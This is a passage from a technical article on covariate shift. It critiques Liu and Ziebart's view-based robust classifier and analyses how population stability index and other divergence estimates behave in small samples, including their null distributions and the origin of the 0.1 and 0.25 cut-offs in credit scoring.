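Liu and Ziebart fit one logistic regression on all the features to estimate the joint ratio, and another on each view to estimate that view's ratio. Dividing one ratio by the other gives the weights. The regressions use first-order features, so the log of each estimated ratio is linear in the inputs. This is correct for normal distributions with equal variances, but it cannot represent a change in only a feature's spread. Strong regularisation also pulls the estimated ratios towards 1, which reduces extreme weights but understates real shifts.

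Their Theorem 4 bounds the error from fitting θ to a limited sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case test loss of the fitted classifier exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case loss by at most

n log(2n/δ) / (4Mm),

where n is the number of features, m the number of training examples and M a measure of how sharply the objective curves around its minimum. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m. With 57 features, 100 examples, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, it is 1.10 in natural logarithms, more than the entire loss of a uniform yes/no prediction (0.69).

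The theorem assumes that all density estimates are accurate and that the players solve their game exactly. It compares the fitted θ with the best θ for the same grouping of features, so it holds whether the grouping is good or bad. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality as though every statistic varied over a range of length 1. The weighted statistics of a stable view can range up to the largest weight, so the bound should grow with the square of that weight. In the card example, where the largest weight is 3, the bound would be nine times as large.

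### Results on four datasets and on multilingual text

For the four UCI datasets, Liu and Ziebart first split the data by the value of one feature, then drew training and test examples from the two parts with unequal probabilities along a principal component. They repeated this 30 times. The 2017 paper does not give the base of its logarithms, but its remarks about which losses are close to random are consistent with base 2, as in the 2014 paper, so the column for uniform predictions below uses base 2.

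| Dataset | Features | Classes | Uniform | View-based | Robust, one view | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 7 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.039 | 1.105 | 1.385 | 1.299 |
| Vertebral | 6 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.577 | 0.830 | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| Vehicle | 18 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Spam | 57 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.853 | 1.804 | 1.981 | 0.969 |

The view-based classifier had the lowest average loss on every dataset, although Liu and Ziebart consider it comparable to the one-view robust classifier on Seed. The results on Vertebral fit their explanation well, since the one-view classifier was slightly worse than logistic regression there and the view-based one was much better than both.

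Spam shows the largest gain, but excessive caution cannot fully explain it. A classifier that was only too uncertain would have a loss of at most 1, and the one-view classifier had a loss of 1.804, so it must have made confident mistakes. This should be rare in theory. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, note that the robust classifier's test loss is, with high probability, no greater than the average entropy of its own predictions, which is at most 1 for two classes. Some assumption behind that guarantee evidently failed on Spam, probably because the density estimates were poor, given 57 features and 100 examples from each distribution. The initial split may have made things worse, because if it put high values of a feature in one set and low values in the other, the true densities would not overlap at all.

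In the text experiment, one of two languages changes between training and test. The experiment used documents in six categories, with 500 for training and 500 for testing. A uniform prediction has a loss of 2.58.

| Training | Test | View-based | Robust, one view | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French | German, French | 1.88 | 2.44 | 11.04 | 10.39 |
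| English, German | French, German | 1.69 | 2.38 | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| Italian, German | French, German | 1.96 | 2.48 | 8.40 | 7.59 |
| English, Italian | German, Italian | 1.94 | 2.54 | 12.72 | 8.31 |

A loss of 1.88 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct category is 27%. The one-view classifier's loss of 2.44 corresponds to 18%, barely above the 17% of a random guess. Logistic regression's loss of 11.04 corresponds to about 1 in 2,100. Here the one-view classifier was too cautious, and it did not use information that the French view contained.

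However, the task is an easy test for the sorting step. Only one view changes language between training and test, so it is obvious which view is stable and which has shifted. Covariate shift also assumes that the relation between features and category stays the same. There is no reason to expect this for the changed view, because its features summarise English words in training and German words in the test.

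Liu and Ziebart keep the threshold at 0.1 throughout and do not report how many features fell below it. They also do not try a random split of the same size or treat every feature as stable. The results support giving some features their own density ratios, but they do not show whether a divergence below 0.1 is a good way to choose those features.

The same paper contains experiments with a robust classifier for 0-1 loss, which counts errors and ignores confidence. This classifier treats all features as one view, so the sorting rule is not used. On the four UCI datasets, its accuracy was 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher than that of the same kind of classifier fitted without accounting for the shift.

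### Later work on robust prediction

Several extensions of the 2014 game keep the single joint ratio. *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart) applies the game to active learning, where a model selects the examples that people label next. *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to numerical outcomes. Rezaei and colleagues added a penalty for unequal true positive rates between groups.

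In their 2017 kernel paper, Liu and colleagues reduced needless uncertainty in another way, by making the adversary match more statistics, which limits how uncertain its labels can be. In a synthetic example, going from first-order statistics to statistics up to the third order lowered the test loss from 0.74 to 0.53. This method doesn't require classifying any feature as stable or shifted, but every added statistic has to be estimated from the training sample.

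All these methods depend on the density ratio. Liu (2016), in *Robust Classification under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning*, listed the requirements on that ratio among the open problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, describe the earlier methods as suitable only for low-dimensional data. They train one neural network to estimate the ratio alongside another that classifies images. They tested this on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet. On the images that people found hardest to match to their labels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.269 to 0.013. But they warn that the learned ratios may not match the true ones, because the classification task also influences them. The chain-rule argument for a marginal criterion would not carry over to such ratios.

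*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) addresses the overconfidence that large values of P_train(x)/P_test(x) cause. Its method weights training examples by the smaller of P_test(x)/P_train(x) and a constant C, and scales test predictions by the smaller of C·P_train(x)/P_test(x) and 1. The first cap prevents a few training examples from dominating, and the second prevents the ratio from raising confidence. The version for 0-1 loss had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 of 21 comparisons, while the one-view robust classifier never did. On one task of sorting newsgroup posts, the double-weighting method's error was 22% and the robust classifier's was 42%. The comparison did not include the view-based classifier, so it does not show whether caps would make sorting features unnecessary.

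Work from 2025 and 2026 concentrates on importance weighting and errors in its density ratios. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that importance weighting can be fragile even under seemingly minor shifts, and stresses the need to find out when it can be avoided. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) adds a preliminary regression model whose correction term cancels the leading error from the estimated ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier theory assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly, and develops estimates for the unbounded case. These results matter for the view-based classifier because it needs a separate set of estimated weights for every stable feature.

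The recent method closest in purpose comes from *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It learns a small set of derived features from the labelled training data, then estimates the density ratio for those features only. If the derived features keep all the information in the inputs about the label, weighting on them preserves the test loss, and the error bound depends on the number of derived features instead of the number of original inputs. With 57 inputs, 5 derived features and moderately smooth functions (a smoothness index of 2), a hundredfold increase in data would shrink the main term of the bound by 64% instead of 14%. Jiao and colleagues also show that a shift in an irrelevant input can do harm by making the weights more variable, even when the ratio is known exactly. Because their method selects information by its relation to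 the label, it can still use an input whose marginal has shifted a long way if the label depends on that input.

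## Estimating the divergence from samples

An analyst has to estimate J from a sample of each distribution. Samples from the same distribution differ by chance, and because most estimators of J cannot go below zero, these differences bias the estimate upward. The size of the bias depends on the number of observations and on the estimator. With 100 training and 100 test examples, as in Liu and Ziebart's experiments, a ten-bin histogram gives an estimate above 0.1 for most unshifted features. A simple logistic regression can instead miss real shifts, with an estimate that stays near zero even after a feature's standard deviation has doubled.

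### Histograms

To estimate the divergence with a histogram, the analyst divides the range of a feature into B bins, computes the share of each sample that falls in each bin, and enters the shares in the PSI formula. The categories of a categorical feature serve as its bins. For a continuous feature, the analyst has to choose how many bins to use and where to put the edges.

Wide bins can hide shifts, because merging values can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. If a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 in both populations, and its variance is 1 in training and 4 in the test data, J is 1.125. Two bins that meet at zero each hold half of either population, so the binned J is zero. Ten bins that each hold a tenth of the training population give 0.49. They miss more than half of the divergence because the two outer bins combine moderately large values with very large ones, for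 which the density ratio is far more extreme. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, call fixed bins inefficient for heavy-tailed distributions, since the probability of a tail bin is hard to estimate.

Narrow bins keep more of the shift but hold fewer observations. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, work out the cost for a histogram with a small correction for empty bins. Suppose that there are n training and m test observations, and that P_test/P_train is at most f in every bin. For samples that are large enough relative to B and f, the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate of KL(P_test||P_train) is proportional to

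(B/m + Bf/n)² + (log f)²/m + f/n.

The squared bracket is the bias, which grows with the number of bins, and the other terms are the variance. The training sample must be about f times as large, because the estimate depends heavily on bins that are rare in training and common in the test data. J also includes the reverse direction, so the stricter requirement applies to both samples.

Bu and colleagues also construct an estimator that replaces the logarithm with a polynomial where counts are low, which reduces the bias by a factor of log B. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) describes a similar gain, with the best estimator doing about as well on n observations as a histogram does on n log n. This helps with a feature like a postcode, which may have almost as many values as there are applicants. It matters little with ten bins, because a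 plain histogram is already efficient when the number of bins is fixed and the samples are large.

### The null distribution

The null distribution of an estimate is the way it varies from sample to sample when nothing has shifted. For the PSI, a short calculation gives its average. If both samples come from a distribution with bin probabilities p_i, each term of the PSI is approximately the squared difference between the two observed shares, divided by p_i. That difference has variance p_i(1 − p_i)(1/n + 1/m), so the term averages (1 − p_i)(1/n + 1/m), and the B terms add up to (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). The full distribution is approximately

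PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) χ²,

where χ² is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, that is, a sum of B − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the corresponding results for two other measures. A KL divergence in one direction follows half of this distribution, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence one eighth of it.

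Consider a feature with ten bins, 100 observations in each sample and no shift at all. The PSI averages 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, which is already well above a cut-off of 0.1. It exceeds 0.1 whenever the chi-square variable exceeds 5, and with nine degrees of freedom that happens 83% of the time. In a dataset with 57 such features, the rule would classify about 48 of them as shifted although none had moved. With 200 observations in each sample the rate falls to 35%, and with 500 to 0.3%. The number of bins matters as much as the sample size:

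| Bins | Average PSI, 100 per sample | Called shifted, 100 per sample | 200 per sample | 500 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 29% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 83% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.38 | over 99.9% | 95% | 16% |

The chi-square approximation tends to understate how often large values occur in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several settings, treating the training proportions as known exactly, so that 1/n drops out of the formula. With ten equal bins, 50 test observations and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples, compared with 19% under the approximation. With 100 observations, it reached 0.25 in 0.9% of samples, compared with 0.3% under the approximation. When they simulated a real shift with J = 0.1, the PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples with 50 observations but in 0.03% of samples with 500. The same shift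 could therefore lead a bank to rebuild its model or leave it alone, depending on how many customers it had.

The critical value depends heavily on whether the training proportions are known. du Pisanie and colleagues approximate it by simulation. They draw m observations from the training proportions, calculate the PSI between the simulated and training proportions, repeat this many times, and take the 95th percentile. This works if the training sample is much larger than the test sample. If both contain 100 observations and there are ten bins, the procedure gives a critical value of about 0.17, half the correct 0.34, and the PSI of an unshifted feature exceeds it almost half the time.

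One of their examples has this problem. They compare two samples of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%, and report a p-value of 0.15%. Allowing for sampling error in both samples raises it to about 2.5%. The example still supports their main point that a test with enough data will detect a change of no practical importance, since J is only 0.0001.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked their null distributions by comparing pairs of normal samples at a 5% significance level. With no shift and 200 observations per sample, the false-alarm rate was 5.6% for the PSI, 6.1% for KL and 4.3% for Jensen–Shannon. Over all combinations of sample sizes from 200 to 1,000, the rates ranged from 3.4% to 7.1%. They then moved one mean by 0.25 standard deviations. With 200 observations per sample, the PSI detected the shift 32% of the time and Jensen–Shannon 27%. With 1,000, all three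 measures detected it about 96% of the time.

That shift has a J of only 0.0625, so a cut-off of 0.1 on the true divergence would class the feature as stable. A significance test with 1,000 observations nearly always rejects, because its null hypothesis is that there is no shift at all. The estimated PSI can also exceed the cut-off when the true divergence is below it. With ten bins, the estimate averages about 0.15 at 200 observations per sample and 0.08 at 1,000, so an analyst who applies the cut-off directly will usually class the feature as shifted with the smaller samples and stable with the larger ones.

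Some figures in Karasan and Hekimoğlu's 2026 paper need correcting before anyone reuses them. For ten bins and 1,000 simulated borrowers, they give a 5% critical value of 0.0991 for the PSI. Their formula gives 0.002 × 16.92, or about 0.034, and 0.0991 would be right for samples of about 340. The conclusions they draw from it still hold, because the smallest PSI they compare with it is 0.28. They also report an average PSI of 0.018 for unshifted samples of 500, where the formula gives 0.036. The false-alarm rates seem unaffected, because a fixed critical value of 0.0991 would have produced false alarms 36% of the time at 200 observations and almost never at 1,000, instead of the 4% to 6% they found.

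Sudjianto and Burakov propose another test that divides the PSI by a standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Their squared standard error is Σ (p_i − q_i)²(1/n_i + 1/m_i), where n_i and m_i are the two counts in bin i. If nothing has shifted, this is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times the PSI, so the square of their test statistic is approximately PSI/(1/n + 1/m), which has the chi-square distribution above. With ten bins and no shift, the statistic therefore exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5% point of the normal distribution, about 97% of the time at any sample size. The normal approximation fails because J is at its minimum when the distributions are equal, so small errors in the shares affect it only through their squares.

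### Empty bins

The chi-square approximation also assumes that every bin contains observations. If a bin is empty in only one sample, the PSI is infinite. This is rare with ten equal bins and 100 observations, but common in the tails. If a bin has a true probability of 1% in both populations, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of two samples of 100 has no observations in it.

Analysts often put a small number in the empty bin, and the choice of number can decide the verdict. Suppose that a bin holds 1% of the training sample and none of the test sample:

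| Share assigned to the empty bin | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.138 |
| 1 in a million | 0.092 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.003 |

In a training sample of 100, that 1% is a single applicant. With the smallest filler, this applicant alone raises the feature's divergence above a cut-off of 0.1.

No single value for replacing zero counts is right for every distribution. Bu and colleagues prove that without a limit on the density ratio, no estimator of KL divergence is reliable for all pairs of distributions, no matter how large the samples are. Their proof uses a yes/no feature like this one. Half of population P answers yes. In population Q, the probability of a yes is either 1 in 2,000 or e^−1000, which is practically zero. A sample of 100 from Q will usually contain no yes in either case, so the data cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet KL(P||Q)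 is about 3.1 in the first case and 499 in the second.

When the ratio is bounded, Bu and colleagues add a constant c to every count from Q before calculating the shares. With c = 1, ten bins and 100 observations, an empty bin gets a share of 1/110, or 0.9%. For J, the analyst would have to add the constant to the counts from both samples. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite without an added constant, and the bin in the table would add 0.0035 to it.

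*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* introduces a modified PSI that spreads one extra observation equally over all the bins and adds the resulting fraction to both shares inside the logarithm. With ten bins and 100 observations in each sample, the fraction is 0.0005, and the bin in the table contributes 0.030. In large samples the modified PSI is almost identical to the original.

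The plain PSI was often infinite in the paper's simulations, which compared 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 draws from another whose mean was up to 2.5 standard deviations away. When software chose the bins automatically, only 4 of 1,800 comparisons had a finite PSI. Using four wide bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, removed most of the infinite values, but they remained common for small samples with large shifts. The paper advises against a single cut-off because PSI values depend on the sample sizes and some features matter more to a prediction than others.

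It also wrongly describes the indicator as a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. If a feature's mean moves by one standard deviation in each of two years, J is 1 for each year but 4 for the whole period. A bank that adds up yearly PSI values can therefore badly underestimate the total change.

### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate avoids bin edges by placing a small bump on every observation and adding the bumps up. For training observations X_1 to X_n, the estimated density at x is

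(1/nh) Σ K((x − X_i)/h),

where K is the shape of the bump, often a normal curve, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. The analyst estimates both densities, takes the log of their ratio at each observation, and averages over each sample as in the usual estimate of J.

A wide bandwidth makes the two distributions look more alike. Smoothing with a normal kernel of bandwidth h adds h² to the variance of each distribution. For two normal distributions with equal variances, a bandwidth of one standard deviation therefore halves J, so a true J of 0.18 becomes 0.09. In the example with N(0,1) and N(0,4), a bandwidth of 1 reduces J from 1.125 to 0.45.

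Narrow bandwidths make the estimate noisy, as narrow bins do, and sensitive to outliers. If a test observation lies ten bandwidths from the only training observation near it, the training density estimated with a normal kernel is e^50 times smaller at the test observation than at the training observation. If the test observation also counts towards its own test density, and no other test observation is close, its log ratio is about 50, which adds 0.5 to the estimate in a sample of 100.

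Moon, Sricharan and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Estimation of Information Divergence*, derive the best bandwidth h for estimating a divergence. With N observations in each sample and d features, the two main sources of bias are proportional to h and to 1/(Nh^d), and balancing them gives a bandwidth proportional to N^(−1/(d+1)). The usual rule for estimating a density gives N^(−1/(d+4)). With one feature and 100 observations, ignoring constants, the two bandwidths are 0.10 and 0.40. A default bandwidth chosen for density estimation can therefore be much too wide for estimating a divergence. *Nonparametric Estimation of Renyi Divergence and Friends* (2014) finds that correcting a plug-in estimate makes it converge faster.

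Kernel estimates are also inaccurate near the edges of a feature's range. If a feature cannot be negative, a kernel centered near zero still assigns some probability to negative values, so the estimated density near zero is too low. *Generalized Exponential Concentration Inequality for Rényi Divergence Estimation* (2016) reflects the data across the boundary before smoothing and keeps the estimated densities between fixed limits. Reflection requires knowing where the boundary is, and it works best if the density is almost flat there.

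Moon and colleagues avoid this correction by taking a weighted average of estimates made with different bandwidths. They choose the weights so that the main bias terms cancel, which can make some weights negative. For sufficiently smooth densities, the mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Their theory requires both densities to stay above some positive value throughout a common, bounded range, which allows a truncated normal distribution but not an ordinary one. The gain is greatest for a view of many features, because the leading bias of a single kernel estimate shrinks as N^(−1/(d+1)). With ten features, increasing N from 100 to 10,000 would reduce that bias by only about a third.

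### Nearest-neighbour distances

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the density ratio from distances. To estimate KL(P_train||P_test), take each training observation in turn and measure two distances: ε_i, to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other training observations, and ν_i, to its k-th nearest neighbour in the test sample. If ν_i is much larger than ε_i, test observations are sparse in that region. The estimate is

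(d/n) Σ log(ν_i/ε_i) + log(m/(n − 1)).

Swapping the samples gives an estimate of the divergence in the other direction, and adding the two estimates gives an estimate of J. The only tuning choices are the distance measure and k. A small k uses only nearby observations, which keeps the bias low but makes the estimate vary more. *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (Çadırcı and Singull, 2026) suggests values such as 3, 5 or 10.

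For any fixed k, their conditions for convergence to the true divergence include bounded densities that are continuous almost everywhere, and tails that are not too heavy. With one feature, a moment of order slightly above one must be finite, which excludes the Cauchy distribution. Zhao and Lai allow heavier tails, but their bound on the bias then shrinks more slowly as the samples grow. For a single feature with normal tails, the bound is proportional to N^(−2/3) log N, where N is the smaller of the two sample sizes. With Cauchy tails, it is proportional to N^(−1/3) log N. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 reduces the first bound by 91% and the second by 57%. Zhao and Lai also prove that no other method can have a much better worst-case rate under their assumptions.

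This method has different weaknesses from a histogram. Near a boundary, an observation's neighbours can lie on only one side, which distorts the estimated density. Repeated values are a worse problem because they produce distances of zero, which make the logarithm infinite or undefined. The method therefore cannot handle the card input, where every applicant answers yes or no, and rounded incomes can cause the same problem. The estimate can also be negative even though J cannot, and a rule that only checks whether the estimate is below 0.1 will classify a feature with a negative estimate as stable.

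Distances have a clear advantage over bins when a view has many features. Liu and Ziebart's language views each have 100 numbers, so a histogram with ten bins per number would need 10^100 cells. But distances depend on the scale of each feature. Converting one feature from euros to cents can change which observations are neighbours, even though the true divergence stays the same.

### A classifier that separates the samples

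A classifier that tells training from test observations, like Liu and Ziebart's logistic regressions, gives the density ratio without an estimate of either density. By Bayes' rule,

P_test(x)/P_train(x) = [P(test|x)/P(train|x)] × (n/m).

The tuning choices are the type of classifier, the terms it includes and the amount of regularisation. A classifier that is too simple will miss shifts, while one that is too flexible may separate the two samples almost perfectly by chance, which makes the estimated ratios extreme.

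First-order logistic regression is a simple case. Its estimated log ratio is a + bx, where a is the intercept and b the slope. Averaging this over the test sample and subtracting its average over the training sample removes a, so the estimate of J is

b × (test mean − training mean).

If nothing has shifted and there is no regularisation, b is approximately the difference in means divided by the variance. The estimate is then the square of that difference measured in standard deviations, and its null distribution is (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square with one degree of freedom, compared with nine for the ten-bin histogram. With 100 observations in each sample, the estimate exceeds 0.1 about 2.5% of the time, compared with 83% for the histogram.

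The regression has a low false-alarm rate, but it can miss shifts that leave the mean unchanged. If the two sample means are equal, the best slope is zero and the fitted ratio is 1 for every value of x. For N(0,1) against N(0,4), the estimate of J is then zero, although the true value is 1.125. Sample means usually differ a little by chance, but with 100 observations in each sample, the regression would still estimate J below 0.1 about 97% of the time, as it would if the distribution had not changed.

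Adding x² to the regression solves the problem for normal distributions, because the log of their density ratio is exactly quadratic. The extra term also adds a degree of freedom, which raises the false-alarm rate at 100 observations per sample from 2.5% to 8%. A logistic regression with a separate term for each of ten histogram bins reproduces the PSI exactly, along with its nine degrees of freedom. Each added term lets the estimator detect another kind of shift, but also adds noise when there is no shift.

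Liu and Ziebart consider first-order features sufficient in most cases. It is unclear whether they also used a regression on such features for K, but if they did, their rule checks for little besides a change in the mean.

Their regularisation could make the estimates less sensitive still. They set its strength to

λ = D[1 + (2 + √2)√log(1/σ)]/√(2m),

where D is the largest range of any feature, here at most 1, σ is 0.05 and m is the number of observations. This gives 0.49 for m = 100, or 0.35 if m counts both samples. Suppose that they add λ times the squared slope to the average log loss. For a feature with a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope then shrinks to between 1% and 1.5% of its unregularised value, and the estimate of J shrinks in the same proportion. Practically every feature would pass.

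The results are mixed on whether the estimated weights were nearly constant. An ordinary support vector machine and an importance-weighted one had the same accuracy to three decimals on all four UCI datasets, as one would expect if they were. However, weighting changed the log loss of logistic regression, most of all on the spam data. The weights come from a regression on all the features together, so they provide little information about the ratios for single features.

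### Remedies

A permutation test gives a reference value suited to the data and the estimator. The analyst pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into groups of n and m, and recalculates the divergence. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of the results estimates how large the divergence would get by chance. Each repetition has to redo every step that depends on the data, including choosing bin edges, filling empty bins and selecting a bandwidth. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend permutation tests when bins hold too few observations for the chi-square approximation.

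A parametric bootstrap draws new samples from a fitted distribution instead of shuffling the data. Çadırcı and Singull use one to test whether a sample is normal. They fit a normal distribution, simulate samples from it, and compare the observed divergence with the simulated ones. To test for a shift, an analyst could fit one distribution to the pooled training and test data and draw both simulated samples from it.

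An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples each sample separately, is less suitable because it adds more sampling error to that already in the data. With ten bins, 100 observations in each sample and no shift, the PSI averages 0.18 but the PSI of the resampled data averages about 0.36, so a simple percentile interval will be too high.

Equal-frequency bins, which each hold the same share of the training sample, are less likely to be empty than equal-width bins and suit skewed features better. With ten bins, every training share is exactly 10% by construction, but the bin edges still depend on which training observations were drawn. The training distribution is therefore still estimated, and the 1/n in the null distribution remains.

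Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest at least five expected observations per bin, preferably ten, and at least 400 observations in each sample. These conditions make the chi-square approximation accurate, but they do not prevent unshifted features from exceeding a cut-off of 0.1. With twenty equal bins and 100 observations, which meet the minimum of five per bin, nearly every unshifted feature exceeds it. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that analysts use the standard PSI cut-offs without reference to the risk of declaring a shift where there is none or missing a real one.

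Reporting the PSI for several numbers of bins helps to separate noise from shift. With 100 observations in each sample and no shift, the PSI averages 0.08 for B = 5 bins, 0.18 for B = 10 and 0.38 for B = 20, roughly in proportion to B − 1. A large shift in the mean gives a high PSI even with five bins, and adding bins then changes it by a smaller proportion.

To keep a fixed cut-off, an analyst can also subtract the expected noise, (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), from the PSI. With ten bins and a cut-off of 0.1, this lowers the false-alarm rate from 83% to 12% at 100 observations per sample, and from 35% to 2.5% at 200. At 1,000 observations per sample, the correction is 0.018, and the choice of cut-off matters more than the noise.

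## What a threshold of 0.1 or 0.25 means

The usual cut-offs, 0.1 and 0.25, come from credit scoring. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) point out in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* that they aren't derived from a statistical model. Each cut-off also permits very different changes in different kinds of features.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Potgieter and colleagues traced both thresholds to the 1994 book by Lewis that gave the PSI its name. In Lewis's example, a lender compares the credit scores of current applicants with those of the applicants used to build the scorecard. If the PSI is below 0.10, the populations are alike and the lender need not act. Between 0.10 and 0.25, the lender should look for the source of the difference. Above 0.25, either the applicants or the lender's policies have changed substantially, and the scorecard may need rebuilding. Lewis did not state a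 hypothesis that could be tested with these thresholds.

Textbooks on credit scoring repeated the numbers, sometimes noting that they were arbitrary. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) credits the rule to one of these textbooks, from 2006, instead of to Lewis. Software then made the index easy to compute. Pruitt (2010) described how to add it to SAS Enterprise Miner, a data-mining program, at the card company PREMIER Bankcard, which wanted it partly to catch data errors caused by programming changes and partly to satisfy regulators. Machine-learning engineers later reused the index for single features and kept the same bands, according to *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?*, a page by Arize, which sells monitoring software.

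The cut-offs, first used for a single score, were thus applied to any number of separate inputs. A credit score weights each input by its relation to default, so a change in the score's distribution is a change in predicted risk. A change in one input's marginal may not affect predicted risk, and the PSI is the same whether or not it does.

Potgieter and colleagues also looked for a rationale after the fact, by asking how far the shares of the bins must move for the PSI to reach 0.1. With five equal bins, the typical change is between 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points. With ten, it is between 2.5 and 3.6. An approximation explains both results. For small changes,

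J ≈ Σ (p_i − q_i)² / q_i,

and with equal bins this is the average squared relative change. At J = 0.1, a typical bin has gained or lost about 32% of its share, and at J = 0.25 about 50%, whatever the number of bins. This gives the cut-offs a meaning, but no reason to think that a change of 32% is harmless.

### How large a change they allow

The conversions below assume that J is known exactly. If only the mean of a normally distributed feature moves, J is the square of that shift measured in standard deviations, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 correspond to shifts of 0.32 and 0.5 standard deviations. In the simulated scorecard, where the logarithm of the amount outstanding has a standard deviation of 1, J reaches 0.1 when every applicant's debt grows by 37% and 0.25 when it grows by 65%.

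If only the spread changes, J reaches 0.1 when the standard deviation grows by 25% or shrinks by 20%. It reaches 0.25 when the variance doubles or halves. J treats the two directions alike, even though a wider test distribution contains more extreme cases than the model saw in training, while a narrower one stays within the range covered in training.

For a yes/no feature, the permitted change depends on how common a yes was in training:

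| Share of yes in training | Share in test at which J reaches 0.1 | Share in test at which J reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.5% | 74% |
| 10% | 21% | 29% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

A binary feature with a share of 50% reaches the lower cut-off when that share grows by about a third, to roughly 66%. A flag carried by one applicant in a thousand can become thirty times as common before it reaches the same cut-off, because each term of J multiplies the change in a share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old. When a flag rises from 1% to 6%, for example, the ratio is 6 and its logarithm is 1.79, which multiplied by the change of 0.05 gives a term of only 0.09.

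Falls are even harder to detect. A flag's frequency can drop from 1% of applicants to one in two million while J stays just below 0.1. J becomes infinite only when the flag disappears completely.

J can therefore be low for a rare flag even when the flag's frequency differs severalfold between training and test. In Liu and Ziebart's classifier, a flag that rose from 1% in training to 6% in test would count as a stable view. But for applicants with the flag, the ratio of training to test probability would be 1/6, so the view would lose five sixths of its influence on their predictions. A simpler method that uses only the stable or shifted label would not correct for the change.

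### Fixed cut-offs and significance tests

Critics of the fixed cut-offs want critical values that depend on the sample size and the number of bins, as in a significance test, mainly because the PSI is noisy in small samples. Burakov and Sudjianto computed the weekly PSI for the number of credit enquiries in a public dataset of loan applications. It jumped in April 2020, when lockdowns reduced the sample to as few as 82 applications in a week. With ten bins, 82 applications would give an average PSI of about 0.11 even if applicants had not changed. A smaller rise began in May and lasted, and they regard only this one as real drift.

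Their remedy is to put a 95% confidence band around the PSI and act only if the band stays above zero. Looking for persistence over many weeks is sensible, but the band is not a reliable check because, with ten bins and no shift, it lies entirely above zero about 92% of the time. The test they proposed in 2025 has the same flaw. Comparing the PSI with its null distribution avoids the problem.

Some people defend a fixed cut-off because a significance test on a large sample detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and Visagie say that samples of 10,000 to 100,000 are common in the South African credit market. They simulated an unshifted scorecard with ten equal risk groups a million times at each of four sample sizes, the smallest of which was 1,000. The PSI never reached 0.1. The critical value for a 5% significance test was much lower, about 0.017 for 1,000 applicants and 0.00017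 for 100,000.

They then let one group shrink from 10% to 9.5% of applicants while another grew to 10.5%. J is 0.0005, but with 100,000 applicants the test rejected stability more than 99.9% of the time. They report nearly the same rate when every group moves by only 0.1 percentage points. That rate looks too high, since the chi-square approximation gives about 56%. Their argument doesn't depend on the reported rate, because a larger sample would bring it close to 100%.

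*Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the age, sex and cancer types of patients in a US cancer registry between 2000 and each year from 2015 to 2020, and between those later years. Chi-square tests were significant for most comparisons, although Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.09. The paper recommends the PSI instead, because it was low for consecutive years and high for comparisons with 2000. The highest PSI was 2.96, for age in 2000 and 2016.

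However, Lu and colleagues entered percentages such as 14 into the formula instead of proportions such as 0.14, which multiplied the result by 100. The correct value is 0.0296, and all their corrected comparisons fall below 0.1. By the usual rule, the age distribution was stable between 2000 and 2016, although patients aged 65 to 69 rose from 13.6% to 16.5% of all patients and those aged 75 to 79 fell from 13.6% to 10.5%. The change is still statistically significant. With about 243,000 patients in one year and 288,000 in the other, the chi-square statistic is roughly 3,900, well above the 5% critical value of 24.

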